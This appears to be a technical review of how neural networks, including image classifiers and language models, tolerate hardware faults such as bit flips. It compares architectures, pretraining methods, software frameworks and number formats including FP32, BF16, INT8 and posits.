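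Networks that differ in accuracy allow a broader test. Laskar and colleagues list both accuracy and fault-injection results for the thirty networks in their study of dangerous misclassifications. They flipped one random bit in the output of a random layer, 3,000 times per network, using images that the network had classified correctly. They then counted how often the prediction stayed the same. (They call this masking, although the scores may have changed.)

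Without faults, VGG16 is 71.18% accurate and MobileNetV2 is 71.07% accurate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The faults changed 103 of VGG16's predictions and 19 of MobileNetV2's. Chance cannot plausibly explain a fivefold difference with this many injections.

Across all twelve ImageNet networks, the linear correlation between accuracy and the share of predictions left unchanged by faults is 0.26. This weak correlation depends on the two VGG networks, which are among the less accurate and by far the most fragile. Without them, it is −0.39. For the thirteen networks trained on CIFAR-100, the correlation is −0.15.

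These correlations are uncertain because the margin of error for a typical CIFAR-100 network is about half a percentage point, as large as most of the differences between the networks. A weak link between accuracy and resilience could go undetected here, but it would be of little use for choosing a network.

Whether a network classifies an image correctly is also a poor guide to whether a fault will change its prediction. Laskar and colleagues repeated the injections on images that each network had originally misclassified, and those predictions were about as stable as the correct ones. For ResNet50, 98.33% stayed the same in both groups. This makes sense if most harmful bit flips produce values so large that they determine the output regardless of the image.

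### How pretraining changes resilience

Many developers take a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own task. The initial training, called pretraining, can use labelled images or a self-supervised method, which needs no labels. For example, the network can learn to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image.

*Self-Supervised Pretraining and Quantization for Fault Tolerant Neural Networks* (Milazzo, Fosson and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods in ResNet-50 by flipping many bits in the weights at once. At the paper's rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per bit, a network with 25 million 32-bit weights has about 240 flipped bits, so the test was much harsher than the single faults in ReADLBench.

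Without protection, accuracy collapsed in much the same way whatever the pretraining. The differences appeared when the group added activation clipping, which sets any activation above a chosen limit to zero. A simple version called ActMax uses the highest activation seen in fault-free runs as each layer's limit. With ActMax and 3 × 10⁻⁷ flips per bit, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Labelled pretraining | SwAV (self-supervised) | DINO (self-supervised) |
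|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 59.2% | 89.9% | 93.1% |
| PatternNet, satellite images | 46.3% | 83.7% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.9% | 7.7% | 35.5% |

The satellite results are the most relevant to this question because those networks have about 99% accuracy without faults. Anyone choosing among them by accuracy would have seen almost no difference.

Milazzo and colleagues attribute the advantage to the activations. They measured how many activations exceeded the limits set by ClipAct, a more elaborate method that searches for the best limit in each layer. The share was more than 10% in some parts of the ImageNet network with labelled pretraining, but generally below 0.01% with self-supervised pretraining. If normal activations rarely exceed the limit, clipping removes corrupted values without destroying much useful information.

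The ranking also depends on the protection and the dataset. With ClipAct, the EuroSAT networks kept about 92% accuracy at more than three times the fault rate, whichever pretraining they had. A developer would therefore have to test the network with the protection the product will use. On RSI-CB256, another satellite dataset, SwAV did worse than labelled pretraining.

### Training against faults and against adversarial inputs

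Some training methods improve both accuracy and resilience. Fault-aware training injects faults during training so that the network learns weights that still work when some values are wrong. *FAT* (2020) did this with faults that fix a whole channel (the output of one filter) at a constant value. At low injection probabilities, its networks had higher accuracy than ordinarily trained ones, both without faults and in the worst case under these faults. At a probability of 15%, one of its two methods gave lower fault-free accuracy than ordinary training.

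The improvement in accuracy is not very surprising, because random disturbances during training are a common way to stop a network from memorising its training images. Dropout, for instance, switches off random activations. *Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks* (2019) notes that dropout also improves resilience to errors, as does weight decay, which penalises large weights. However, Cerón Viveros found that weight decay made no difference to resilience in networks trained with SGD.

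Later work has applied fault-aware training to networks that store weights in a few bits. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) reports that VGG-13 with 4-bit weights can tolerate stuck-at faults in up to 20% of its bits. The method moves each weight to the nearest value that the faulty memory can still hold, which requires knowing which bits are stuck. Noto (2025) adapted fault-aware training to networks that are already trained and found better resilience to bit flips in software and on a reprogrammable chip (*Improved robustness of FPGA dataflow accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks*).

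A developer might also expect a network that resists adversarial inputs to resist hardware faults, since both involve unwanted changes to numbers. An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it.

In *RESQ*, Soltan Mohammadi, Nazari and colleagues (2026) first trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to give similar scores for an image and for a copy without the lowest bits of each pixel, so that small changes to the image would affect the output less. Fault-free accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.82% to 92.13%, and resistance to adversarial inputs improved. But the retrained network tolerated flipped bits in its weights less well than the original did.

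The group then froze the layers that mattered most for adversarial resistance and trained the others with injected bit flips. This recovered part of the lost fault tolerance and further improved adversarial resistance, whereas adversarial training had improved only the latter.

RESQ's final networks withstand faults much better than the originals. With 1% of bits flipped, the final ResNet-18 kept 74.71% accuracy, against 9.99% for the unprotected version. But the final network also used a different number format and stored three copies of its most important bits, so the gain does not show what training alone can achieve. It is also unclear whether accuracy without faults fell, because one of the paper's tables gives 92.82% for the original ResNet-18 and 91.69% for the final one, while another reverses the two numbers.

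Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, saw the same conflict in small networks that classify handwritten digits. As they set more of the weights to zero, the network trained on adversarial images began to lose accuracy earlier than the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network had also trained for five extra rounds, so the adversarial images may not be the only cause.

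Their five runs also varied far more with faults than without. Without faults, the adversarially trained networks averaged 98.35% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. With 40% of the weights set to zero, they averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. The runs differed in both their weights and the positions of the faults, so either could have caused the spread, but the nearly identical fault-free accuracies did not predict it.

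The conflict probably arises because adversarial training limits the network's response to small changes in the image. It does not limit the response to changes in the weights, and a hardware fault can change a weight by far more than an attacker is allowed to change a pixel.

### The case for putting accuracy first

Accuracy without faults still matters because hardware faults are rare, and a 91% accurate network misclassifies 900 of 10,000 clean images even when the hardware works correctly.

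By a rough calculation, faults cause far fewer errors in ResNet20 than the network makes without them. At the SRAM fault rate that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite, a bit flips in its unprotected weights about once in 24,000 hours. If the device reloads its weights once a day, a flipped bit stays for 12 hours on average, so a fault is present about 0.05% of the time. If faults make 1% of classifications wrong during that time, they add about 5 errors per million classifications. The network makes 90,000 errors per million without faults. Raising accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent 1,000 errors per million, 200 times as many as removing every fault.

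Laskar and colleagues reply that errors from hardware faults are more dangerous than ordinary mistakes. On ImageNet, an average of 26% of the predictions changed by faults were safety-critical, 4.1 times the share among ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the share was 37%, 2.3 times that among ordinary mistakes. But ordinary mistakes are much more common. The ImageNet networks misclassify about 25% of clean images, and if 6% of those mistakes are safety-critical, that is 1.5% of all images. A random bit flip changed about 1.9% of predictions, and 26% of that is 0.5%. Even if a fault struck during every classification, ordinary mistakes would still account for about three times as many safety-critical errors as faults would.

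Accuracy therefore matters most to a buyer who wants the fewest wrong answers across a whole fleet. The fleet-wide average is less helpful for permanent faults, because their damage is concentrated in a few devices. If a stuck exponent bit ruins a ten-class network in a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, the device will produce about 97,000 wrong answers an hour until someone replaces the chip or the system detects the fault. Developers can look for ordinary mistakes in a test set before release, but a permanent fault may appear years later in a device whose network passed every accuracy test.

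Safety rules also limit hardware failures separately from accuracy, so higher accuracy cannot compensate for them. If 1% of bit flips cause a failure, ResNet20 in unprotected SRAM has a failure rate of 411 FIT, about forty times the 10 FIT limit for a self-driving car's main chip. This estimate would be the same if the network were 99% accurate.

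## How much do architecture, dataset and software framework change the result?

Retrained copies of a network have different weights, so it is not very surprising that they respond differently to the same faults. ReADLBench also allows a stricter comparison, between two versions of a network with the same weights. Bolchini and colleagues converted each trained PyTorch network to TensorFlow, confirmed that the fault-free accuracy was almost identical, and injected the same list of faults into both versions.

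The framework had little effect on how often a fault changed the predicted class (SDC-1). It had a much larger effect on the share of masked outcomes, in which the scores stay exactly the same:

| Network | Masked outcomes in TensorFlow, compared with PyTorch | Difference in SDC-1 rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, all three datasets | 4.09 to 6.82 points more | 0.280 points for ResNet18 on GTSRB, at most 0.006 for the others |
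| MobileNetV2 | Over 15 points fewer | At most 0.006 points |
| GoogLeNet on GTSRB | About 6 points fewer | Negligible |
| GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 | About 0.2 points more | Negligible |
| DenseNets and VGGs | Mostly within 1 point | Up to 0.074 points on CIFAR-10, at most 0.002 on the other datasets |

A single fault that corrupted the output for every image in one framework and none in the other would cause an SDC-1 difference of 0.006 points. Even a difference of 0.074 points amounts to only about 12 such faults. By comparison, two retrained copies of ResNet20 differed by 0.28 points.

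ResNet18 on GTSRB is the exception, with a gap equivalent to about 47 ruinous faults. Sampling can't explain it, because both versions had the same weights and faults. Bolchini and colleagues offer no specific explanation. The cause could be faults that produce infinite or NaN scores, if the two versions handle those scores differently when picking the highest one.

Conversion to TensorFlow raised the share of masked outcomes for the ResNets and lowered it for MobileNetV2, but almost all of the change came from outcomes that moved between masked and non-critical. The predictions hardly changed in either case, so the shift in the masked share doesn't show that the ResNets became safer or MobileNetV2 more fragile.

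Results for the segmentation network DeepLabV3 show even more clearly that the masked share is a poor guide to safety. In their companion paper, Bolchini and colleagues report that 79.9% of outcomes were masked in PyTorch and 88.69% in TensorFlow. But critical outcomes were also more common in TensorFlow, at 2.31% against 1.35%. This difference, about 18 of the 1,852 faults, would be within the 99% margin of error for two separate samples. But both versions were tested on the same list of faults, which makes the comparison more sensitive. The difference is significant if at least about ten faults are critical in both versions, which seems very likely because the weights are identical.

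### Rounding and convolution algorithms

Bolchini and colleagues attribute the differences to rounding and, for DeepLabV3, to the frameworks' convolution algorithms, which they could not control.

Rounding affects the result because a fault counts as masked only if every score matches the fault-free run to the last bit. Rounding usually removes the effect of a flip in the lowest mantissa bit of a weight, but the filter uses the same weight at up to 1,024 positions in a 32×32 image, so some of its outputs will probably change. Whether those changes reach the scores depends on thousands of later roundings, which depend on the order in which the software adds the products. None of this affects safety, because a difference in the seventh digit almost never changes the predicted class.

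The convolution algorithm can also alter the effect of a large fault. The direct method, which libraries often carry out as one large matrix multiplication (GEMM), multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products. The Winograd method saves multiplications by combining inputs and weights first. For inputs d₀, d₁, d₂ and weights g₀, g₁, g₂, it calculates one output as

(d₀ − d₂)g₀ + (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2 + (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2.

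Multiplying this out gives d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂, the same result as the direct method. With inputs 1, 0 and 3 and weights 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, both methods give 0.5.

If a fault turns the middle weight into 1.7 × 10³⁷, the direct method still gives 0.5 because the input under that weight is zero. In the Winograd method, the other two weights are lost to rounding when the computer adds them to such a large number. The second and third terms become 2.6 × 10³⁷ and −2.6 × 10³⁷, which cancel, and the output is either −0.4 or 0 depending on the order of addition. ReLU turns both into 0, while the correct value is 0.5.

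This would often not change the prediction. In the neighbouring output, the corrupted weight is multiplied by the input of 3, so that output is enormous under both methods. This is consistent with the small SDC-1 differences in the classifiers. In segmentation, where a single pixel of a new class makes an outcome critical, a few lost values could matter more.

The experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from the framework itself, because each framework also had its own injection program and the hardware varied. The PyTorch classifiers ran on an NVIDIA RTX 3060 Ti graphics card, and most of the TensorFlow ones ran on a newer card from the RTX 4060 series. Running both frameworks on both cards would show whether the hardware contributed. Hardware is a less likely cause for DeepLabV3, which apparently ran on the same type of card in both frameworks.

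Bolchini and colleagues conclude that faults in weights affect two implementations of a network in similar ways, but they expect larger differences for faults in the processor.

### Why were so few faults masked?

For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the masked shares of 41.65% in PyTorch and 46.65% in TensorFlow look too low for a random sample of stuck-at faults. Half of all stuck-at faults match the stored bit and change nothing, so a random sample of 16,627 should contain about 50% harmless faults, with a standard deviation of 0.39 percentage points. The two shares are about 21 and 9 standard deviations below that. The expected share is in fact above 50%, because rounding and inactive filters also mask some of the faults that do change a weight.

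Neither paper on the suite mentions this shortfall. The most likely explanation is that the injector flipped each listed bit, as cad-polito-it's documentation suggests. The length of the ResNet20 list fits stuck-at faults slightly better, since the sample-size formula gives 16,625 for them and 16,609 for flips. But the length reflects only how the group sized the sample and doesn't show what the injector did.

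If the injector did flip the bits, something else must have masked the flips in 42% of the outcomes. A graphics card setting could account for nearly all of these. Recent NVIDIA cards, including the RTX 3060 Ti, can shorten FP32 numbers to the TF32 format before multiplying them, which discards the lowest 13 of the 23 mantissa bits. PyTorch does this for convolutions by default. A flip in a discarded bit has no effect, and the discarded bits make up 13 of the 32, or 40.6%, close to the measured 41.65%. Bolchini and colleagues don't report whether this setting was on.

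The sample results in the documentation partly support this idea. Faults in bits 5 and 12, which TF32 discards, were masked for at least 9,998 of 10,000 images, while a fault in bit 13, the lowest bit that TF32 keeps, was masked for only 701. A fault in bit 15 was masked for every image, which doesn't fit, although an inactive filter could explain it. The results also come from a different network, whose first layer has at least 28 filters, compared with 16 in ResNet20.

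TF32 might also explain why the masked share differed so much between frameworks. If one framework used TF32 for a layer and the other used full FP32, the masked share would differ by many percentage points, but the predictions would barely change.

The injector may instead have simulated stuck-at faults while the software's scores varied between runs. In that case, at least one in six classifications under harmless faults would have had to differ from the golden run, and part of the masked share would measure the software's repeatability rather than the effect of faults.

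Two tests could distinguish between these explanations. Running the network twice without a fault would show whether its scores are repeatable. Sorting the published results by bit position would show whether the masked share drops sharply between bits 12 and 13, as expected under TF32. If the injector flipped the bits, a true stuck-at campaign on ResNet20 should produce about 71% masked outcomes (50% plus half of 41.65%). The ranking of the networks by SDC-1 rate would probably change little, because all the rates would roughly halve.

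### Architectures and datasets

Comparing architectures within the suite is harder than comparing frameworks, because only the dataset is held constant. Each combination of architecture and dataset has only one trained copy, with its own training settings and fault list. Two copies of ResNet20 differed by 0.28 points, and separate fault lists add a margin of error of about the same size when the rate is 1%. A difference of a few tenths of a point between, say, a VGG and a DenseNet is therefore weak evidence about the architectures.

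Rates for faults in FP32 weights should also be similar across architectures, because most of the damage comes from the top exponent bit sticking at 1, which makes up one in 64 stuck-at faults (1.56%) in any architecture. That fits the exhaustive campaigns on CIFAR-10, in which ResNet20 and MobileNetV2 had almost the same SDC-1 rate despite their different sizes and structures. Architecture seems to matter more for faults in activations, where Laskar and colleagues found a fivefold difference between VGG16 and MobileNetV2.

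The dataset affects the score partly through the number of classes. With more classes, a ruined network is less likely to be right by chance, so faults that ruin the network would produce an SDC-1 rate about a tenth higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. More classes can also leave smaller gaps between the top class scores, so moderate disturbances may change more predictions. The suite can't separate these effects from the effects of retraining, because each dataset requires a new final layer and new weights.

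Rules about which layers to protect do not transfer reliably, even between convolutional networks. Ruospo and colleagues found about 50% more unsafe faults in LeNet's convolutional layers than in its fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input. In the small YOLO network, only the first convolutional layer stood out. They conclude that each network needs its own analysis.

The chip can also change how layers rank by vulnerability. *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages* (Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues, 2026) simulated bit flips in the registers of a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that could switch between four sizes. Eight of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers were least vulnerable on the smallest grid, 32×32, and three were least vulnerable on the largest, 256×256. An engineer who ranked the layers on one grid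 could therefore protect the wrong ones on another.

### Transformers and language models

The suite includes only convolutional networks, so it leaves out most newer vision systems and all large language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses each new token as input for the next.

Flips in exponent bits also do the most damage in language models. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, flipped bits in the weights and activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, stored in BF16, a 16-bit format with the same 8-bit exponent as FP32. Flips in the sign and mantissa had no significant effect on accuracy below a rate of 10⁻⁵ per bit, but exponent flips could be catastrophic at 10⁻¹². Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, also found that certain exponent bits cause most of the damage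 in 16-bit language models. This is expected, because flipping a given exponent bit multiplies a number by the same factor in any architecture.

It is less clear whether language models are inherently more fragile. Ko and colleagues compared two Llama models with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, running 100 trials at each error rate. ResNet-50 kept its accuracy up to 10⁻⁹ flips per bit, and its accuracy collapsed in most trials at 10⁻⁷. The larger Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B, lost accuracy at 10⁻¹⁰ and did no better than guessing at 10⁻⁹. They put the gap at two to three orders of magnitude. They suggest that attention amplifies a corrupted value and that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve it.

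Much of that gap could reflect model size. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so at the same error rate the two Llama models have about 40 and 320 times as many corrupted weights. Residual connections can't fully explain the gap, because ResNet-50 has them too. Comparing models at the same error rate per bit is still right for someone choosing a model for a device with unprotected memory, but it doesn't show that a single fault does more harm in a transformer.

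Ko and colleagues' results also allow an estimate of the harm per fault. When they flipped only the top exponent bit in Llama-3.2-1B, at an average of about 1.5 flips per trial, 10 of 100 trials fell to near-chance accuracy. At a tenth of that rate, one trial did. Both results are consistent with a roughly one-in-fifteen chance that a single such flip reduces the model to near-chance accuracy, although the second rests on a single trial. Nearly all of those flips would have hit activations, which outnumber the weights by about 156 to 1 in this test, so the estimate can't be compared directly with ReADLBench's results for weights.

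The harm a transient fault does in a language model depends on when it occurs, in a way that has no counterpart in an image classifier. Huang and colleagues built the injection tool LLMFI and used it on three openly available models and 13 tasks, including reasoning, mathematics and programming. A language model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results, which it reuses for every token it generates. Faults during this stage, or while the model produced its first token, did more harm than later ones because everything that follows builds on those results. Timing matters less for the stuck-weight faults in ReADLBench, since a permanently stuck weight would affect every stage.

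The location of the most vulnerable layers also seems to differ. Huang and colleagues found that errors in early transformer blocks sometimes correct themselves, whereas Ruospo and colleagues attribute much of LeNet's vulnerability to early convolutional layers, where faults disrupt everything the network extracts from the image. In the language models, layers that increase the number of values reduced the spread of errors, while layers that decrease it made errors worse. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, also showed some self-correction.

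Fault lists are also harder to reuse with language models. Renaming the layers was enough to move ReADLBench's lists between frameworks, but language models from different companies divide the same functions into different layers, so a fault list for Llama would not fit another company's model. Huang and colleagues designed their tool to work around this problem, as did Howard.

SDC-1 has no direct equivalent for generated text, because a fault can change the wording and leave the answer correct. Huang and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on each task, noting that a disturbance that ruins one task may not affect another. To compare faulty runs with a fault-free run, they made the models always choose the most probable token. Many chatbots choose partly at random, so their answers vary even on healthy hardware.

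Test images need to be chosen more carefully for vision transformers than results on convolutional networks might suggest. DeepVigor+'s estimates for convolutional networks hardly depended on the number of images, but the kind of image matters for vision transformers. Ahmadilivani and colleagues found that these models' failure rates varied by up to a factor of ten depending on how confident the fault-free model was about the chosen images, both in software injections and when they exposed chips to a neutron beam. They warn that small random sets of images can substantially underestimate the failure rate. A test set with mostly easy images could make a vision transformer look safer than it would be in fog or at night, when its confidence is likely to be lower.

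*On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (August 2026) takes the strongest position on generalisation, arguing that findings from image classifiers and language models do not transfer to models that generate video because the architectures differ. This difference is a good reason to test video models separately, and the researchers knew of no earlier study that had done so. But the claim is probably too broad when applied to the effect of individual bits, since a video model with FP32 or BF16 weights would have the same vulnerable exponent bits.

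## How does the number format change the result?

FP32 weights are fragile because they have a wide exponent, and flipping one exponent bit can multiply a number by 2¹²⁸. Other formats have a narrower exponent or none. ReADLBench's classification scheme includes several of these formats, but Bolchini and colleagues have so far released only FP32 networks. The evidence on other formats therefore comes from separate studies, each with its own networks and faults.

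### What one flip does to 0.05

FP16 and bfloat16 (BF16) both use 16 bits but divide them differently. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. BF16 keeps FP32's 8 exponent bits but has only 7 mantissa bits, so it covers the same range as FP32 with less precision. Ko and colleagues note that this range makes training more stable. The two common versions of FP8 are E5M2, with 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits, and E4M3, with 4 and 3. All of these formats have a sign bit.

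INT8 has no exponent. It stores a whole number *q* between −128 and 127, and the software recovers the weight as

weight = S × (q − Z).

Quantisation converts a network's numbers to integers using a scale S and a zero point Z. S is the size of one step, and Z is the integer that stands for zero. With S = 0.005 and Z = 0, INT8 covers weights from −0.64 to 0.635 and stores 0.05 as 10.

A posit has no fixed boundary between exponent and fraction. The sign bit is followed by a run of identical bits, called the regime, which ends at the first opposite bit. In the current standard, each further bit in the run changes the number by a factor of 16. Two exponent bits follow, and the fraction takes the remaining bits.

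The table shows the worst single-bit flip for a weight of 0.05, which the two 8-bit floating-point formats round to 0.047 and 0.051.

| Format | Bits of the stored weight | Most damaging flip | 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | `0 01111010 1001101` | highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| FP16 | `0 01010 1001100110` | highest exponent bit | 3,276 |
| FP8, E5M2 | `0 01010 10` | highest exponent bit | 3,072 |
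| FP8, E4M3 | `0 0010 101` | highest exponent bit | 13 |
| Posit, 16 bits | `0 001 11 1001100110` | sign bit | −22.4 |
| INT8, scale 0.005 | `00001010` | highest bit | −0.59 |

The posit result looks odd because flipping a posit's sign bit also changes its magnitude. The effects of flips in the regime are harder to predict, since they can move the boundaries between the fields. A weight just below 1 consists almost entirely of ones after its first regime bit. If that bit flips, the run of ones fills the rest of the word and the weight becomes 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. Posits are safer than BF16 for small weights, but a flip can still produce an enormous value. Few researchers have studied faults in posit hardware.

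### Why INT8 limits the damage to a weight but not to a layer

The highest bit of an INT8 number is worth 128 steps, so a single flip can change a weight by at most 0.64 at this scale, which is about the size of the largest weight the format can hold. The filter's output will be wrong, but it will still depend on the other weights and the picture.

A quantised network also stores a few numbers that each affect much more than one weight. One is the scale, which is often an FP32 number that a whole layer shares. If the scale's highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, every non-zero weight in the layer becomes 2¹²⁸ times as large.

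Such a hit is unlikely. *From Arithmetic to Logic* gives the probability that a random flip in a layer's stored bits lands in the scale or the zero point as

(B_Z + B_S) / (n × B_w + B_Z + B_S),

where *n* is the number of weights and the B terms are the bits in the zero point, the scale and each weight. For a layer with 2,304 INT8 weights, an 8-bit zero point and a 32-bit scale, this is 40 / 18,472, or about one in 460. An FP32 version of ResNet20 has 268,346 highest exponent bits, one for each weight. An INT8 version with one scale for each of its twenty layers has only twenty in its weight scales. Many designers give each filter its own scale to improve accuracy, which adds more of these bits but limits each one to a single filter.

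Biases are constants that the network adds to its sums. A bit flip in a last-layer bias raises or lowers the score of one class for every image, so it can do more harm than a bit flip in a weight.

Converting a layer's output back to 8 bits can limit the harm from a bit flip in the accumulator, the register that adds up the products. The accumulator usually has 32 bits even when the weights have 8. Suppose it holds 5,000, which stands for an output of 0.5, and the chip divides by 100 to get an 8-bit result of 50. If bit 30 of the accumulator flips, the sum rises to over a billion, but the chip caps the result at 127, which stands for 1.27. If the layer passes on a floating-point result instead, the output becomes about 107,000. *ReaLM* (2025) reports that in quantised language models, the harm from errors in the high bits stopped increasing beyond a certain point where the chip converted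 outputs back to INT8.

### Early comparisons of floating and fixed point

Fixed-point numbers are integers scaled by a power of two, so designers describe them by their number of integer and fraction bits. In *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability depending on their Data Representation* (2020), Ruospo, Bosio and colleagues compared five fixed-point formats with FP32, using the digit classifier LeNet-5 in the open-source framework darknet. All formats started from the same trained weights, which lay between −0.6 and 0.6. An unsafe fault is again one that changes the top prediction or moves its confidence by more than 5%.

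The rates for the first layer, relative to FP32, were:

| Fixed-point format | Integer bits | Fraction bits | Unsafe rate relative to FP32 | Accuracy lost without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 15 | 16 | 11.8 times | 0% |
| 18 bits | 1 | 16 | 0.08 times | 0% |
| 16 bits | 7 | 8 | 8.2 times | 0.18% |
| 10 bits | 1 | 8 | 0.17 times | 0% |
| 6 bits | 1 | 4 | 0.51 times | 2.96% |

Fixed point was about ten times worse than FP32 or about ten times better, depending on the number of integer bits. The weights in this network were too small to need any integer bits, but a fault in one can still change a weight greatly. With 15 integer bits, flipping the highest changes a weight by 16,384, and flipping even the lowest changes it by 1, which is more than the largest weight in the network. FP32's worst flip causes a far larger change, but only one of its 32 bits can cause it. For a network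 with small weights, the number of bits that could cause a large change mattered more than the size of the largest possible change.

(The paper calls these stuck-at faults, but the injector inverted the chosen bit in every case. The low masked shares in ReADLBench point to the same practice.)

*A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs* (Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys, 2023) compared FP32 with 32-, 16- and 8-bit fixed point, this time with one integer bit throughout. In ResNet-18, 8.44% of flips in FP32 reduced accuracy by more than 0.5%, compared with 4.2% to 4.6% in the fixed-point versions. Flips that reduced accuracy by more than 10% made up 8.19% of the total in FP32 but less than 1% in fixed point, so most harmful flips were severe in FP32 and mild in fixed point.

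The 32-bit fixed-point version had a slightly higher rate than the 8-bit version, which is puzzling. Its extra fraction bits should make the dangerous bits a smaller share of the total, so its rate should have been about a quarter of the 8-bit version's. The group trained each fixed-point version for its own format, which may have contributed.

Both studies used small networks and older tools. Later work on 16-bit formats supports their main finding that a network is vulnerable to faults when its number format has a wider range than its weights need.

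### The case against trusting quantised networks

By 2024 many researchers regarded quantised networks as resilient to bit flips. Gongye and Fei argued in *One Flip Away from Chaos* that the evidence covered only weights. They flipped each of the roughly 47,000 bits in the complete file of a small INT8 digit classifier, one at a time, and ran each altered file on real hardware, a commercial AMD-Xilinx accelerator.

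About 64% of the flips left accuracy unchanged, but 8.7% stopped the program, 8.1% locked up the system, and 4.5% caused a severe loss of accuracy. Very few of the severe outcomes came from the weights and biases, where only 0.33% of bits were dangerous, compared with 22% to 35% in the code for the layers. The biases of the last layer were an exception, because a flip in one of their two highest bits could reduce accuracy from 93% to 46%.

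Some of the dangerous bits in the code belonged to scale factors. In one example, flipping one bit changed a factor from 134 to 6. The chip divides its sums by this factor, so the results became about 22 times too large. Most of them hit the ends of the 8-bit range, and the network's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. In larger ImageNet classifiers, flipping the highest bit of a layer's scale factor had the same effect in more than half of ResNet-18's layers and in 35% of cases in ResNet-50.

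Gongye and Fei's conclusion that quantised models are at least as vulnerable as floating-point ones goes too far for random faults. Weights and biases made up only a tenth of the small classifier's file, and about four-fifths of the serious outcomes were crashes or lock-ups, which are at least visible. The ImageNet result concerns 17 scale factors in a network with over 11 million weights. A random flip will almost never hit one of them, and a designer could store three copies of each with almost no extra memory. But the study does show that testing INT8 weights alone cannot establish that a quantised network is safe.

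A number format that tolerates random faults may still be vulnerable to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose which bits to flip. *SBFA* (2025) reports that chosen flips can ruin language models in both BF16 and INT8.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Milazzo and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with INT8 weights and activations. On ImageNet, accuracy stayed near its fault-free level up to one flip per 10,000 bits. At one flip per 1,000 bits, or about 200,000 flipped bits, the network with labelled pretraining lost 13.66 percentage points. The unquantised network's accuracy collapsed at far lower flip rates.

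Part of that contrast comes from the baseline. The group injected faults into the unquantised network as if its weights were 32-bit fixed-point numbers with 15 integer bits. That layout did almost twelve times worse than FP32 in the first layer of LeNet-5. The comparison shows that INT8 tolerates many faults, but it doesn't measure INT8's advantage over real FP32.

Quantisation also reduced accuracy before any fault occurred. The networks pretrained with SwAV and DINO lost about 10 and 7 points on ImageNet. On the EuroSAT satellite images, the quantised network with labelled pretraining was only 25.52% accurate, and those with SwAV and DINO were below 12%, close to guessing among ten classes. Faults can hardly make such a network worse, so a flat curve there is not evidence that the format resists faults.

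In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) physically disturbed a memory chip that held four image classifiers in FP32, FP16, INT8 and 4-bit integers (INT4). Although the share of corrupted bits was similar in all formats, the floating-point networks lost almost all their accuracy after a single disturbance, while the INT8 version of VGG-11 still had about 70% top-1 accuracy. INT8 offered the best balance of fault-free accuracy and resilience.

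The corruption pattern may have favoured INT8. The group looked in particular at bytes that became 11111111 or 11111110. Either one produces NaN when it is the high byte of an FP16 weight. In INT8 they represent −1 and −2, which are among the smallest weights in magnitude. A disturbance that pushed bits towards zero could give a different margin between the formats.

*From Arithmetic to Logic* offers a theoretical ranking: one-bit weights are the most resilient, followed by plain integers, integers with a shared scale, and floating point. The reason is that a flip adds a bounded amount to an integer but multiplies a floating-point number. The paper also concludes that fewer bits are better, which needs a qualification. If each bit flips with a small probability *p*, the expected squared change in a *B*-bit integer is about

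p × (4^B − 1) / 3.

Measured by the expected squared change in a weight, INT4 has no real advantage over INT8. If each bit flips with probability *p*, the expected squared change is 0.546*p* for INT8 with steps of 0.005 and 0.544*p* for INT4 with steps of 0.08. INT4 needs steps 16 times as large to cover the same range of weights. In squared steps, the figures are 21,845*p* for INT8 and 85*p* for INT4, a 257-fold difference that arises because these units ignore the size of the step.

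Huang and colleagues ran their main tests on language models in FP16, where a single bit flip lowered the three models' average accuracy on a task by at most about five percentage points. The bit layouts suggest that accuracy could fall further in BF16. The worst flip multiplies a weight by 65,536 in FP16, but by 2¹²⁸ in BF16 and FP32. A random flip is also twice as likely to hit an exponent bit in BF16 as in FP32, because exponent bits make up half of a BF16 number and a quarter of an FP32 number.

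*Fault Robustness of Custom Floating-Point and Integer Formats* (Haripriya and Tudu, ICML 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. Haripriya and Tudu tested fourteen formats, including 8-bit floating point, on three image classifiers and three datasets, using random faults that flipped several bits at once. The best compromise was E4M11, a 16-bit format with 4 exponent bits and 11 mantissa bits. Its worst-case accuracy loss from exponent faults averaged 6.1%, compared with 34.6% for FP16 and 36.2% for BF16, and its fault-free accuracy was 0.23% below that of FP32.

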